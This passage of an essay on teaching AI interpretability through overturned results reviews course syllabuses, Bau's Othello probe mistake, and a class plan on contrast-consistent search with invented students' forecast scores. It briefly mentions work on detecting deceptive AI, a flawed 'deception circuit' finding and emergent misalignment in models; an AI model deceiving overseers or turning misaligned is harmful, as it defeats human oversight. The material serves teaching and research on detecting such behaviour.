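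After large projects failed to replicate many well-known psychology findings, Chopik and colleagues (2018) developed a one-hour lecture for undergraduates on this replication crisis and on ways to make research more reliable, and surveyed students before and after it. Neoh (2021) reports in *Teaching Reproducibility*, a set of slides for discussing the study, that 97% of students recognised that media coverage was not an accurate guide to a study's reliability, and that most agreed with current proposals for reform. The slides don't include the corresponding percentage from before the lecture, so the 97% is weak evidence of what the lecture taught.

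After the lecture, students trusted psychological studies slightly less but saw psychology as more similar to the natural sciences. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that teaching about failures makes students dismiss a whole field. The study compared students' answers before and after the lecture, so some may have given the answers they thought the lecturer wanted. Surveys around a single lecture also can't show whether the lower trust lasts or eventually affects students' interest in the field.

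It is also hard to say whether a slight loss of trust is good or bad. The forecasters in the psychology prediction markets were too optimistic about replication, so a student who began with similar beliefs would be right to become more sceptical. But a student can lose trust in strong and weak findings equally and be no better at telling them apart. To check which has happened, a teacher could have students estimate the chance that each of 20 findings replicated, before and after the lecture. If the lecture improved their judgement, their estimates should fall for the findings that failed to replicate and stay high for those that did replicate. If it only made them more sceptical, all the estimates should fall by a similar amount.

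### The distance to alignment research

The strongest evidence on learning from errors comes from the tasks least like research, such as decimal problems, which have one right answer. In the CCS paper, by contrast, the figures were accurate and the mistake was in a conjecture about what they meant. Researchers still disagree about which tasks would fairly test SAEs.

Students in these experiments also usually know that they are looking for an error, whereas a reader of a new paper does not know whether it has a serious flaw. A student who calls every paper flawed will find every error, so a test of research judgement would have to include sound papers and count false alarms. The mixture of correct and incorrect examples in Große and Renkl's experiment is closer to this than a set of five failures would be, although the students studied those examples to solve problems, not to decide which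 ones to trust.

The studies of real papers, by contrast, use realistic tasks but provide poor evidence. They rely on comparisons without a control group, students' self-assessments or a few visible successes. The self-assessments are a particular concern because Adams and colleagues found that the pupils who learned more enjoyed the lesson less. An alignment course that chose its exercises by student feedback might therefore drop the ones that worked.

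None of these studies followed students into research careers to see whether they chose better problems or made fewer unsupported claims. The experiments on erroneous examples were done in other fields, and the Amsterdam course, which did teach machine learning, had no comparison group. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether lessons on overturned results improve judgement in machine learning or AI safety.

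Such a test would need a lot of students. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $g$ at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{g^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{g^2}$$

students in each of two groups. For the average effect of erroneous examples, 0.136, that is about 850 per group, or more than eleven years of the Amsterdam course. One year's intake, split in half, could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.46, which is close to the benefit of worked examples in general and over three times the average for erroneous ones. Most AI safety courses are probably much smaller, so a single class that finds no improvement will have learned very little about whether the lessons work.

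## How courses present these results and how a class could use them

No experiment has shown that lessons on overturned results improve judgement, but students are already reading many of the original papers. Courses from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they also assign the critiques and in what they ask students to do with them. Their syllabuses are limited evidence, because a reading list leaves out what the teacher said in class.

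### Which critiques reach the reading list

Byron Wallace's *Actionable Interpretability* seminar at Northeastern University (spring 2026) does the most to pair papers with critiques. For the session on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), students read a paper on extracting interpretable features alongside Heap and colleagues' paper on random transformers. The session on describing activations in words assigns Patchscopes and LatentQA, but Li and colleagues' critique is only a bonus reading, so some students probably skip it. A session called "Some cautionary results" includes the sanity checks for saliency maps, and the next session covers "more optimistic findings".

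Wallace also assigns roles. One student summarises the papers, Reviewer 1 points out their strengths and Reviewer 2 criticises them, and this work counts for 40% of the grade. Reviewer 2 gets practice at finding flaws, but has to find some in every paper, including the sound ones. Neither reviewer has to say how much the flaws matter.

The order of the readings also affects what students can learn. In February, Wallace's students read Makelov and colleagues' explanation of how an intervention can mislead, and in April they read the paper on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). This probably makes them read ROME more critically, but they can no longer discover the problem for themselves. The syllabus also lists the random-transformer paper under its original title, which many readers took as a verdict on SAEs.

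UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a reading group that the statistician Will Fithian helps to organise, lists the original paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS) as the only reading for its week, with none of the later criticism. It also lists Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper alone. Leaving out later criticism is less serious there, since the paper includes its own test on a random model, and two months earlier the group had read the Google DeepMind team's "pragmatic vision", which includes the team's regrets about SAEs. At each meeting a member presents for 45 minutes before a discussion, and the group's standing questions include how to evaluate a paper's claims. A presenter who looked up CCS would have found the critiques quickly, so the students may well have heard about them.

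Introductory courses tend to include criticism of interpretability as a whole. *Unit 4* from BlueDot, which runs online AI safety courses, has four core resources, including "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". Judging by their titles, at least three of the five optional resources are also sceptical. In *Week 6* of MAIA's fellowship at MIT, fellows make the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. This is good practice in arguing, but a student can argue both sides well without checking whether a paper ran a baseline. MAIA's overview also says that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can reveal what models "think but don't say". That is the claim in dispute, and none of the recommended or further readings tests it.

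### What a syllabus misses

The course taught by David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, shows how far a lecture can depart from the written material. Northeastern University (2026) lists the ROME paper and two others, but no critique, for the week on locating facts. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the notes for the opening week, states that the ROME work established that factual knowledge has "a discernible address inside the network".

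In the lecture on 10 February, Bau (2026) was more careful. He told students that most people believe the model's MLP layers store facts, but that this is "not totally proven". He compared the evidence to a tripod with these legs: tracing pointed to the middle MLPs, blocking those MLPs removed much of the effect, and ROME's edits there worked better than other ways of changing a fact, such as fine-tuning.

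The third part of the argument is weak because ROME differs from fine-tuning in its method as well as in where it makes the change. Hase and colleagues kept the method the same and varied the layer, which is the comparison a student would need. Bau's students heard a more modest claim than the one in the notes, but he apparently didn't mention this comparison, which is the strongest reason for the more modest claim.

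The opening notes also list scepticism among the topics for weeks 9 to 11. Bau Lab's *Week 10* notes cover it, with instructions for students to repeat their analysis on a randomly initialised model and on a model trained with random labels, and to check that the interpretation changes. But in the final schedule, that week is a workshop on the students' projects, and no session has scepticism in its title. Students may have learned about these checks in the workshop, or only if they read the notes.

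### How Bau taught a mistake of his own

Bau had already given a lesson in scepticism in week 6, when he told the class about a mistake in one of his own papers. The paper, which Bau (2026) introduced on 17 February, is about Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. To find out whether it kept track of the board anyway, they trained a separate probe for each square to read off the colour of the disc there.

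Linear probes reached at most 79% accuracy, even after Bau had repeatedly pressed his student to make them work. Probes with an extra layer, which can learn more complicated rules, reached 98%. The team published the 98% result as evidence that the model represented the board internally.

Two days later Bau told the class that, within weeks of publication, Neel Nanda had trained the same kind of linear probe on every other move instead of every move, and its accuracy had risen to about 99%. The model represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by its colour.

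A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. If $c$ is $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour when the turn keeps changing. If we look only at every other move, $t$ stays the same and the colour is either $m$ or $-m$. A probe with an extra layer can do the multiplication itself, so part of the 98% came from computation in the probe.

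Bau taught Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels, by comparing a powerful probe to ChatGPT in an exam. If students with ChatGPT score 100% on both the real exam and a nonsense one, the exam doesn't measure what they know. A student asked whether this was unfair, since it seemed to rule out every powerful probe. The class concluded that a score obtained with ChatGPT only means the exam was a poor test, and is no reason to fail anyone.

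The Othello model would have passed a better exam. Nanda's correction gave stronger evidence that it tracks the board, although it changed what the team thought the model was tracking. This is a useful case for students who expect every critique to weaken a paper. The warning sign was the gap between 79% and 98% on what looked like a simple question. Bau told the class he was embarrassed not to have suggested trying part of the data. He now advises students to look at their raw data, and to check whether a noisy result becomes clean on some subset. (A student who tries enough subsets will find a clean one by luck, so the subset needs a reason behind it or a test on new data.)

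In the first of these lectures, Bau also described a surprising result that turned out to be correct. He had expected a model to keep a good record of the earlier parts of a word that spans several tokens, such as "intermittent". Sheridan Feucht, then in the first week of a PhD, found that the model quickly lost that information by the word's last token. Feucht assumed the experiment was wrong and spent a couple of months checking the code and trying other datasets before concluding that it had been right from the first day. Like the poor linear probes, the result contradicted Bau's expectations, but this time the experiment had tested the right question. A collection of published reversals would not include this story, because nobody published anything that needed correcting.

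### Failures without references, and results students recreate

*The Failure Museum*, a chapter of an online book about interpretability, looks like a ready-made source of cases. It describes 14 failures of six types and explains what happened, why it failed and what to learn from each. In one, a team announced a "deception circuit", but the same components responded just as strongly to confident true statements. The deception signal disappeared when the team built a dataset with all four combinations of confident or uncertain and true or false. In another, setting a component's output to zero cut a model's accuracy from 95% to 60%, but replacing that output with the component's output on a different input cut accuracy only to 85%. That suggests about 25 of the 35 lost points came from feeding the model an unnatural value.

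The introduction says that the stories come from papers, blog posts and community discussions, but no case names a paper or an author. The only work the chapter names is SAEBench, the set of SAE tests that Chanin audited. A student can't look up the deception paper, check whether its authors replied or find out whether the story happened as told. In places, the chapter also claims more than the evidence supports. It calls the early study of individual neurons a research programme at the wrong level and presents this as the motivation for SAEs, without mentioning later disputes about SAEs.

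The cases can still work as short exercises. A teacher could stop each case before the explanation, ask students what else could produce the result, and then show the rest. Students learn the same thing about confidence and deception whether or not the team existed. But they can't learn from the chapter how common such failures are, or practise judging a refutation they can't read.

Applicants to Boaz Barak's Harvard course, *CS 2881R* (2025), had to replicate a finding on emergent misalignment. The midterm assignment was to recreate one of five papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. A recreated figure is fairly easy to grade. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg writes that many AI safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities could find out when those results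 fail to hold.

Recreating results doesn't necessarily make students more critical. In feedback to Rinberg, students fairly often asked for more encouragement to challenge contested claims and more time to question the guest speakers. (He had 21 replies from 69 students and used ChatGPT to summarise them, though he found Harvard's own survey very similar.) He also noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics for their projects. If students choose what to recreate, they may leave duller results with weaker evidence unchecked.

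### A class on contrast-consistent search

These courses contain most of the parts of a good lesson on a reversal, though none seems to put them together. CCS is a good subject for such a lesson because the experiments are small, the main critiques are public, and Burns answered some of them. The following plan takes two sessions of about 90 minutes, with some coding in between.

Before the first session, students read a short introduction to linear probes and work through the CCS loss for one pair of statements. Without this background, they would be like the novices who learned little from erroneous examples. The teacher then hands out only the 2022 paper. The teacher leaves in the result for principal component analysis (PCA), because part of the exercise is noticing that this standard method did nearly as well as CCS. A less experienced class could get just the loss, the main results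 and a hint to compare the methods.

After reading, each student writes down the probability that each of several specific claims will hold. One claim might be that untrained probes will score below 60% on every easy dataset, since "CCS finds truth" is too vague to score. The teacher decides beforehand which later result will settle each claim, so that nobody can reinterpret the wording afterwards. Because the forecasts are written down, students can't later convince themselves that they saw the outcome coming.

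Bau does something similar by a show of hands. In the lecture on ROME, he described a model that is given a text listing which object is in which box. The researchers copied the activations for the name of one box into the model's run on a second text, and students voted on which object the model would then output. Most voters expected "peach", the object in the box with the same name in the second text. The model produced "key", the object in the first box mentioned in that text, because the activations had encoded the box's position and not its name. "Key" was not among the choices students were offered. Written forecasts would keep students from copying each other's votes, and a question with several possible answers should include "something else" as an option.

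Each student also proposes one missing experiment and writes what a believer and a sceptic would expect it to show. "Test more models" is a weak answer if both would expect mixed results. "Score the probes before training" is a strong one, because somebody who credits the training should expect a score near 50%. The teacher marks the proposal on whether the two predictions differ and whether a student has the resources to run the experiment. It doesn't need to match a later published experiment, since a good idea may be one nobody has tried. Without this part, the teacher would supply every comparison, as the organisers did in the psychology prediction markets.

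### Running the baselines

Between the sessions, students run two of the comparisons themselves. The teacher saves a model's activations for a few hundred contrast pairs, so nobody needs to run the model. Students then do the following:

1. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, and train CCS from ten random starting points.
2. Score 100 untrained probes on the same test questions, keeping the better of the two readings for each, as the original paper did for CCS.
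3. Run the PCA baseline on the differences within pairs.
4. Train an ordinary probe with labels, to see how much information is available.

All of this should run on a laptop. The teacher needs to try it first, because if CCS does no better than chance on the chosen data, the class will have no success to explain with the baselines.

A class could start with the figures from Burns's exchange with Roger, in which untrained probes are 75% accurate and CCS is 95% accurate. The untrained probes score 25 points above chance, compared with 45 for CCS, yet CCS makes only a fifth as many errors. Students should have to explain why both comparisons are correct before they decide which one answers the paper's question. They should also plot all 100 untrained scores, because the average could be 75% even if a few probes do as well as CCS.

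Students who spend an evening getting CCS to work may also want it to win, as Kantamneni and Engels wanted SAEs to.

### The later papers and the scores

In the second session, the teacher asks everyone to write one reason the results could have gone the other way. A similar exercise reduced hindsight bias in Slovic and Fischhoff's study. The class then reads Roger's post with Burns's replies, and students may revise their remaining forecasts before they see the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. The revisions show whether students can use one negative finding to predict the next. Finally, each student writes the strongest claim about CCS that the evidence still supports. The accuracy figures still stand, so an answer that says only that CCS was refuted is incomplete.

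A Brier score measures the forecasts. If $p_i$ is the probability a student gave to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it didn't, the score over $N$ claims is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a student who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Students do best on average by writing the probability they believe. If a student thinks a claim is 70% likely, the expected score is 0.21 for writing 70%, 0.25 for writing 90% and 0.30 for writing 100%.

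The table lists six claims, their real outcomes, and the forecasts of three invented students. Roger's post settles the first two claims, Farquhar and colleagues the next two, and Schouten and Bloem the fifth. The sixth is about emergent misalignment, which Turner and colleagues reproduced in other models.

| Claim | Held? | Trusting student | Cynical student | Careful student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
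| CCS scores above 85% on UnifiedQA's easy datasets when an outsider runs it | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Untrained probes score below 60% on every easy dataset | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| CCS still sorts film reviews after a random word is added to each prompt | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A probe trained with labels still sorts those reviews | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Removing the consistency term costs CCS at least 20 points of accuracy | No | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
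| Emergent misalignment also appears in other models | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Brier score, all six claims** | | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| **Brier score, only the three that failed** | | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Across all six claims, the cynic scores exactly as badly as the trusting student, and both would have done better by answering 50% every time. If the teacher had used only the failures, the cynic would have scored nearly perfectly and easily beaten the careful student.

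Six forecasts are too few for a grade. If a calibrated student gave 70% to six unrelated claims, luck alone would move the score by about 0.07 in either direction, and claims about the same method are related. The scores are more useful as feedback, or averaged over a class to show which claims nearly everyone misjudged.

### A result that held up and one that is unsettled

The claim about emergent misalignment is included so that doubt is sometimes the wrong answer. Students need to forecast it in the first session, before they learn how any of the claims about CCS turned out. Otherwise, instead of judging the evidence, some would doubt the claim because CCS had just failed, and others would guess that the teacher was now showing them a success for balance. A teacher with more time could add other successes, since one famous example is easy to recognise.

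After using an answer key for CCS, students could take NLAs as the unsettled case, to see what a research question looks like without one. They can forecast the proposed follow-up to Anthropic's auditing test, for example by giving a probability that a verbalizer built from the ordinary model will mention the fictional Oxford study when it reads the misaligned model's activations. Nobody can score these forecasts until someone runs the experiment, so the teacher marks the students' reasons and keeps the forecasts for a later class to open. Wallace's two reviewers also fit best here, because both have a real case to make.

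### Students and AI assistants who know the ending

CCS is well known in AI safety, and some students will have heard about the later criticism. Removing the paper's title and authors may not prevent this problem, because the method is easy to recognise. Before the first session, the teacher can ask everyone privately whether they have read any criticism of the paper. Those who have can prepare Burns's side of the argument, which is harder to find in popular retellings, or help others with the code. They can still make forecasts for practice, but their scores should be left out of the class average. Students in Harvard's course would also know the emergent misalignment result, since they had to replicate it to get in.

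AI assistants are harder to exclude, because recent ones were probably trained on the critiques or can find them. A student who asks one what is wrong with the paper may learn about the random probes and "Banana" within seconds. The simplest solution is for students to write the forecasts and the missing experiment in class with laptops closed, and to be allowed assistants after that. This fits a policy like Harvard's, which encourages students to use generative AI as much as they can and sets more ambitious projects in return.

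Rinberg asked for a "meaningful spin-off" partly so that students had to do more than run Claude Code on existing software, and he expected that AI tools might eventually make even a spin-off too easy. By late 2026 a coding agent can probably produce all four steps of the CCS comparison from a short request. An instructor then learns little about a student from a working baseline, but can still learn from a prediction the student made before the run and the student's explanation of why the result was different.

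The unsettled case has no result to look up yet. A student can ask an AI assistant for a forecast and a proposed experiment, then critique both. The teacher can save the assistant's forecast with the students' and score them together once somebody has run the experiment.
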